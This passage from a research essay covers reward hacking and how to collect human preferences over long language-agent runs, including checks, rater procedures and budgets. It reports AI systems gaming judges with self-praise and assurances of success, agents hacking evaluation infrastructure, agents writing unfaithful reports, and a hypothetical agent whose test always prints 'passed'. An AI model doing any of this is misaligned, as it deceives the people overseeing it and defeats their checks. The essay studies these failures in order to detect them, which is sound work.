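In other cases it is clearer what the model exploited. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a system that learned to predict what a tool would return to an agent. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Another model, SALMON, added comments calling its own answers helpful or perfect, until its developers introduced a rule against such self-evaluation. But in a test with GPT-4 as the judge, stock persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although more elaborate attacks worked.

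Automatic tests are also open to attack. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents tried to game an automatic evaluation called ExploitGym by hacking the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to run in isolation.

### Comparing predicted reward with an independent check

Ibarz and colleagues used the real game score, which they kept out of training, to see that their frozen reward models were failing. Projects without such a score need another check. For a simulated robot, software can check whether the gripper touches the object or where the object ends up. For a program, developers can keep a set of tests out of training, and for a summary, a person with plenty of time can check each claim against the source. A check that is too slow or expensive for training can still be used, because it only has to cover a small sample.

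At regular intervals during training, developers sample new runs from the current policy and average their predicted rewards and their results on the check. If both averages rise, training can continue. If the predicted reward rises while the check result stalls or falls, developers should pause training and look at the runs with the highest predicted reward. They should compare the directions in which the two averages move, because a reward model's scores have no fixed unit. When online feedback changes the reward model during training, they should also rescore older runs with the new version, or a change in scoring could look like a change in behaviour.

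Averages can hide a loophole that affects only a few runs, so it also helps to plot each run's predicted reward against its check. Ibarz and colleagues did this with the game score as the check. With a good reward model, the points lie close to a straight line. If they do so over long stretches but scatter over short ones, the policy could exploit the timing of rewards.

To find which fault is responsible, developers can show the suspicious runs to two groups of raters, one working under normal conditions and the other with the full record and as much time as it needs.

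| Normal raters | Fully informed raters | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | The reward model has a loophole | Add these comparisons and retrain it |
| Approve | Reject | The behaviour misleads raters | Show raters more, such as another camera angle or the error log, or allow more time |
| Approve | Approve | Raters and developers want different things | Rewrite the instructions, or reconsider the check |

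If both groups approve, the check itself may be wrong. For example, the score in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't count deaths, and a developer might reasonably decide that the raters were right to care about them.

Evaluation by the same raters under the same conditions can't serve as a check for reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous", because training on those raters' choices rewards a policy for exploiting their habits. In the programming experiment, the students' approval of the model's answers rose by 14 percentage points, while the full set of tests showed almost no improvement.

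Looking inside the model has not worked as a substitute so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to produce it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, whose misleading code had emerged unintentionally.

An agent's report can be checked against the record of its actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that takes each claim in a report and looks for evidence in the record. It scored 93.06% on 419 real reports, on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector had guidance on the kinds of false claim found in earlier cases, which probably explains much of the difference.

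Developers may be tempted to add a check this good to the reward. If they do, they need another check to replace it, because training will then favor behavior that exploits the first one's weaknesses. Smyth and colleagues' rule, for instance, counts a file as opened once the agent has printed a single line of it. That is fair and generous for agents that have never trained on the rule, but an agent rewarded for passing it could print one line from every file and skip the rest.

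## Collecting preferences over the runs of a language agent

Most comparisons of language agents so far cover either the final output or a single step. Comparisons of whole runs are rarer, and AI systems make many of them, because a person takes so long to read the record of a run.

### Products, runs and steps

Finished products are the easiest to compare because raters can try them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a collection of 6,858 choices between websites that agents had built. Users of Code Arena, a public site, described the website they wanted, tried versions from two unnamed models and voted for one. The collection keeps only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. It also includes the full record of each agent's work, but users were choosing a website, so an agent could win even if it had wasted an hour or deleted someone's files.

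Raters who judge the run itself usually get a narrow question. For the ride-hailing runs, Han and colleagues asked only which agent had made fewer avoidable detours, and encouraged ties. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters judge each pair on one named criterion and ignore everything else, even a failed task. They choose one run, then mark their confidence as 0, 50 or 100. The agent's tools, its rules and the results of its searches are hidden until the rater clicks on them, and raters are told they don't need them for most pairs. This gives raters less to read, but one who believes the agent's description of a result has no reason to open the result itself.

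Wang and colleagues left most of the judging to AI systems in their April 2026 benchmark, which contains 1,171 pairs of runs. Three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. If the scores differed by two points or more, the run went through further review, and the researchers dropped it if it was still ambiguous. They then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one on the same task, and kept the pair only if an AI judge that compared the two directly also preferred the higher-scoring run.

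To check the results, two people independently chose the better run in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, 0.81 for deciding whether any tool was useful, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. So people can agree on which of two runs is better, at least with detailed instructions. But these figures don't measure how often either person agreed with the AI panel.

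The best AI judge picked the preferred run in 70% of pairs. On runs of more than 30 turns, general-purpose AI judges averaged 66%, and reward models that give each run a single score averaged 52%, barely better than chance. Some judges favoured agents that called tools they didn't need or repeated a failed call unchanged, so an agent trained on their choices could learn to make needless calls. An imperfect judge can still be useful for selection. When the best one chose among four attempts by another agent, the score on a test of tool use rose from 48.7 to 55.1, about half the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

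Comparing single steps takes less reading. Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *MATRIX*, trained an agent that answers questions about images and documents. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, software carried out all of them, and an AI judge picked the best. This produced about 11,000 pairs of a better action $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$. The training method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ so that the judge's choices look probable under

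$$\hat P[a^+ \succ a^- \mid h] = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid h)}{\rho(a^+ \mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid h)}{\rho(a^- \mid h)}$$

where $h$ is the request and the steps so far, and $\rho$ is the policy before this training. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in an action's probability in place of its score. If the better action becomes twice as likely as before and the worse one half as likely, then with β = 0.5 the predicted preference is 67%.

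Ashraf and colleagues also asked people to choose the next step from the candidates that the AI judge had ranked. They say they measured how often people agreed with the judge but don't report the rate, so the study doesn't show whether the judge's pairs reflect human preferences. In a separate blind comparison of outputs on 20 tasks, people preferred the trained agent's output 66% of the time and the untrained agent's 21% of the time, with 13% ties. The trained agent had also learned from a large set of example runs, so the 66% doesn't measure the effect of the preference pairs. An automatic test on another benchmark comes closer to measuring it. The agent reached 31% of its goals after training on examples alone and 39% with the preference pairs added.

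Training an agent on judgments of single steps may not improve its longer runs. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (Luo, Cobbley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored ten candidate actions for each screenshot. It could see the correct action, so its task was closer to grading against a known answer than to expressing a preference. A small agent trained on the resulting pairs completed up to 9.3% of computer tasks within 15 steps, compared with 6.9% before training. With up to 50 steps, the three trained versions completed between 8.2% and 9.0%, and the original agent completed 8.8%. Hardware failures affected some of the 50-step runs, but Luo and colleagues also suspect that errors accumulate over a longer run.

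### What automatic tests leave unjudged

When software can check whether an agent succeeded, a test can replace human preference. For example, a test can check that repaired code works or that a booking has the right date. Such tests cost almost nothing to run, and a confident report from the agent does not affect their results.

A passing test result reveals little about how the agent got there. One agent may correct a faulty line while another rewrites half the program, and both may pass. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) compared the code that software agents submitted with summaries of their runs. The code distinguished passing from failing runs most clearly, while the summaries preserved differences in method that the code and the test result did not.

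Part of that difference can also be measured. Han and colleagues had people do the ride-hailing tasks as the customer-service agent, with the same simulated customer, and used their median number of tool calls and messages as a benchmark for efficiency. Counting has limits, though, because some repeated calls are necessary. For example, an agent that edits an order may have to enter the customer's choice of driver again.

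A test also checks for only one reading of the request. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and another the weekend price. A test with a single correct answer would mark at least two of them wrong. Tests can therefore settle whether an agent met the stated requirements, but people still need to judge its assumptions, its detours and the risks it took.

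### What people catch when they review a run

The aquarium task also shows how easily people miss such assumptions. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether summaries help people judge if an agent's answers are correct. The twelve participants used one of three kinds of summary and could also see the full record.

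| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

People accepted wrong answers most readily with the flowchart. They often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, which can be true even when one step has gone wrong. But each summary had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier questions.

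A third study put the list of requirements and assumptions next to the full record, with links between them, and compared this display with the record alone. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and got a reminder after five minutes. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

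People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But those who missed an error were more confident in their verdict with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent recorded as met, even if the agent was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

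A catch rate of 13 in 24 weakens preference feedback. Suppose a rater compares a correct run with an incorrect one that looks equally good. If the rater catches the error 54% of the time and otherwise guesses, they will pick the correct run 77% of the time. Each answer then provides only 0.22 bits of information, and less if the incorrect run has the more persuasive report.

Better displays help more clearly when people are looking things up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, such as which files the agent had produced. With a display that separated reasoning, actions and results, people took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right. With an ordinary display, they took 145 seconds and got 80% right, although one person's score of 50% pulled that average down. These people knew what to look for, so their task was easier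 than that of a rater who has to find an unknown fault.

Suh and colleagues studied runs that were too large to read in full. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and left behind about 170 papers, experiments and other items. Fourteen researchers each spent 20 minutes on a run, once with an ordinary chat log and once with a branching diagram of the agent's decisions. The median rating for how well they understood those decisions was 3.8 with the log and 6.0 with the diagram. The log also recorded the options the agent had rejected, but people often didn't find them. Suh and colleagues collected ratings and did not plant errors, so the diagram may have improved people's understanding or only their sense that they understood. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates the two by planting obvious and silent defects in programming tasks, then measuring how thorough people think they were separately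 from whether they fixed the defect.

Outside experiments, people rarely read all of an agent's output. Before the study by Suh and colleagues, 13 of the 14 researchers said they skimmed the output for what seemed important, and only two said they read it from beginning to end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot checks instead of full reviews, and a small study in which four engineers' attention declined as a task went on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also do some of their oversight before a run starts, by revising the plan or blocking particular mistakes. Choices between finished runs don't capture this earlier oversight.

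### Runs longer than anyone can review

The length of the tasks makes all this harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time.

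A rater doesn't have to repeat the work, but even if reviewing a run took a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, comparing two runs of a 27-hour task would take 5.4 hours. Collecting 700 such comparisons, the number used to train the simulated robots of 2017, would take 3,780 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The tasks in METR's figure have checkable answers, so tests can at least separate successes from failures.

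People already respond to longer runs by reading a smaller part of them. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers about their own work. The one with the shortest runs, of 5 to 30 minutes, spent 30 minutes to an hour making sense of the results, while two whose runs could last 19 hours or more reported spending two hours or more. Raters will sample a long run anyway, so it is better to choose the sample deliberately.

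### A procedure for a 200-step run

No published study has tested a complete procedure for collecting human preferences over long runs. The procedure below combines practices, some with much more evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run automatic tests, then have people compare the successful runs | Tested on agents |
| Mark irreversible actions and errors as keyframes | Tested only on robots, within a larger display |
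| Add the context that each decision depended on | Inferred |
| Show actual results beside the agent's account | Inferred |
| Ask about outcome and decisions separately | Tested only on robots and a driving game |
| Repeat some pairs | Tested only on robots and text |
| Collect new labels as the policy changes | Tested on agents with an AI judge, and with people only on games, robots and text |

Suppose an agent has to book flights and a hotel in Lisbon for two colleagues, spend less than €2,400 and get them home by Friday evening. Two runs, A and B, take 200 steps each. Software checks the names, dates and total price, and both runs pass. Run A costs €2,210 and run B costs €2,300.

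In both runs, the payment service stops responding at step 112. The agent in run A immediately submits the payment again. By luck, the bank declines the second payment, so the customer pays only once. The agent in run B first looks up the booking, finds that the payment went through and continues. Run B shows much better judgment, although run A has the slightly better outcome.

**Keyframes.** Software searches the list of tool calls for actions that are hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names the main kinds: payments, deletions, use of passwords, changes to permissions and messages to other people. It proposes that agents generally get approval before high-impact actions, but a reviewer can use the same list. In run A, the search finds payments at steps 112 and 113, a cancelled hotel reservation at step 151 and an email to the colleagues at step 189. Software also marks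 every error message, which in run A marks step 112 again. If the agent were repairing code, the keyframes would include deleted files, failed tests and changes to code that other people use.

Some serious faults produce no error message or irreversible action. One researcher told Suh and colleagues about discovering by accident that an agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another described a single faulty condition in the code that invalidated a whole experiment. Each run should therefore also contribute two excerpts from random points. These excerpts will miss most such faults in any one run, but across a hundred runs they give some idea of how common the faults are.

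The clip-length rule for robots doesn't help when the relevant information is 50 steps back. To judge the second payment, a rater needs to see the request, the failed payment and the fare that the agent chose at step 64. Software can find step 64 by searching the record for the flight number, and in a code repair it could search for a file name in the same way. The excerpt then contains about six of the 200 steps. In a pilot, raters could judge 20 excerpts and then judge them again with the whole record. If several verdicts change, the excerpts need more context.

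Early decisions deserve extra attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a study in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, because one early mistake can spread to later steps and force a restart. In the Lisbon example, an agent that picks the wrong week at step 10 can do the other 190 steps perfectly and still get the wrong result.

If the bookings take place in a test environment, developers can also restore the situation at step 112 and have the agent continue from there four times. A rater reads the history once and picks the best of the four next steps, much as people did in the study by Ashraf and colleagues. Because all four options start from the same situation, the rater doesn't have to compare a search for flights with a payment.

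The rater should see the agent's final report next to records that software has fetched without the agent's help. For example, the report might read "Everything is booked and paid for," and the records would be the entries from the airline, the hotel and the bank. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart contained two. Showing the log and the cart side by side would have made the difference hard to miss.

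One rater sees the request and the final results of both runs, and answers "Which result is better for the customer?" Another sees the request and the excerpts, and answers "Which agent made better decisions with what it knew at the time?" Each excerpt stops before the result of the action, because a rater who knows that the bank declined the second payment may treat the attempt as harmless. Using separate raters also keeps a sensible-looking process from making a wrong result seem more acceptable. The second question is meant to capture regret, but a similar wording had no reliable effect in the delivery game, so it needs testing on pairs like this one, where the right answer is clear.

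Each question gets its own Bradley-Terry model, and the developers decide how to weigh a cheaper trip against a reckless payment.

Raters see ten of every hundred pairs a second time, with left and right swapped. The repeat comes at least several days later, because someone who has spent 20 minutes on a pair will remember it much better than a two-second clip of robot motion. Developers plant a fault, such as a wrong return date, in another ten pairs to measure how many errors raters miss.

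After each round of training, raters judge runs from the updated agent. Ashraf and colleagues varied how often their agent updated on new comparisons from the AI judge. The agent answered 65% of questions correctly with updates every 500 steps, 61% with updates every 1,000 and 55% with updates every 200. They attribute this to a trade-off between keeping up with the agent's behaviour and having enough variety in each batch. Results varied by almost five points between repeated runs of the finished agent, so the four-point difference between updating every 500 and every 1,000 steps may be chance.

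### The budget in rater-hours

Based on the review studies, comparing one pair of runs takes an estimated 30 minutes of rater time. Two raters each spend about 2 minutes reading the request, for a total of 4 minutes. Judging the two finished results takes about 8 minutes, since people in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took just under 4 minutes per answer. Four keyframes and two random excerpts from each run make 12 excerpts to read. These take 18 minutes at 90 seconds each, the time people took per question with the better display in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

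A rater takes about 7 minutes to choose between four next steps, assuming 3 minutes for the shared history and 1 minute for each option. Raters also read five pairs in full, at 2 hours per run, to find out what the excerpts miss.

| Work in one batch | Number | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs | 100 | 30 min | 50 |
| Repeated pairs | 10 | 30 min | 5 |
| Pairs that other raters judge again, to measure agreement | 20 | 30 min | 10 |
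| Choices between four next steps | 120 | 7 min | 14 |
| Pairs read in full | 5 | 4 h | 20 |
| Total | | | 99 |

Three batches, each from a newer version of the agent, take 297 hours and produce 600 answers about 300 pairs of runs, plus 360 choices of the next step. In that time, the Atari raters could have judged about 223,000 pairs of clips, at 750 comparisons an hour.

If nobody made a mistake, the answers about runs would provide 600 bits of information and the choices of next step 720, an overall rate of 4.4 bits an hour. The choices of next step would provide 17 bits an hour, compared with 4 for the pairs of runs. But they don't show whether good steps add up to a good run, and the computer-use agent fell short on this at 50 steps.

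The total depends most on how quickly people read excerpts. With the ordinary display, they take 145 seconds per excerpt, so a pair takes 41 minutes and a batch about 123 hours. Reading all 300 pairs in full would take 1,200 hours. A developer with only 100 hours could do one batch, but would have no labels for the behaviour that training produces.

### Where the likeness to robot clips fails

Unlike a robot clip, an agent's run has no natural playback speed. The record usually contains the time of each step, but a replay at that speed might show ten minutes of waiting for a program to finish, followed by a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Some agents that work in a browser leave screenshots that software could turn into a film, and two participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggested an animation of this kind. Even then, raters couldn't judge the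 importance of an agent's action by the size of the movement on screen, as they partly can with a robot. A click that pays for a flight looks the same as a click that opens the next page, whereas a robot that falls over looks very different from one that takes a step.

Many consequences of an agent's work also happen outside the record. A slightly longer clip would show a simulated robot's fall, but a longer excerpt from the booking run would not show that the hotel lost the reservation or that a colleague missed a meeting because of the email at step 189. A repaired program may fail only when customers use it. Developers could ask the outcome question again a few weeks later for a small sample of runs, once the trip is over or the code has been in use. By then the agent will have changed, so these late answers are more useful for checking earlier judgments than for training the current version.

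The largest difference from robot motion is that a language agent writes part of the evidence raters use to judge it. A simulated robot can exploit a poor camera angle, but it doesn't produce the images raters see. An agent writes the step explanations, file names, final report and sometimes the tests that its own code has to pass. Raters therefore need to see which lines came from the agent and which came from an outside service. Even a program's output can be the agent's own work, if the agent wrote a test that always prints "passed". For a code repair, the test results shown beside the agent's account should come from tests that the agent could not edit, run on a fresh copy of the code.
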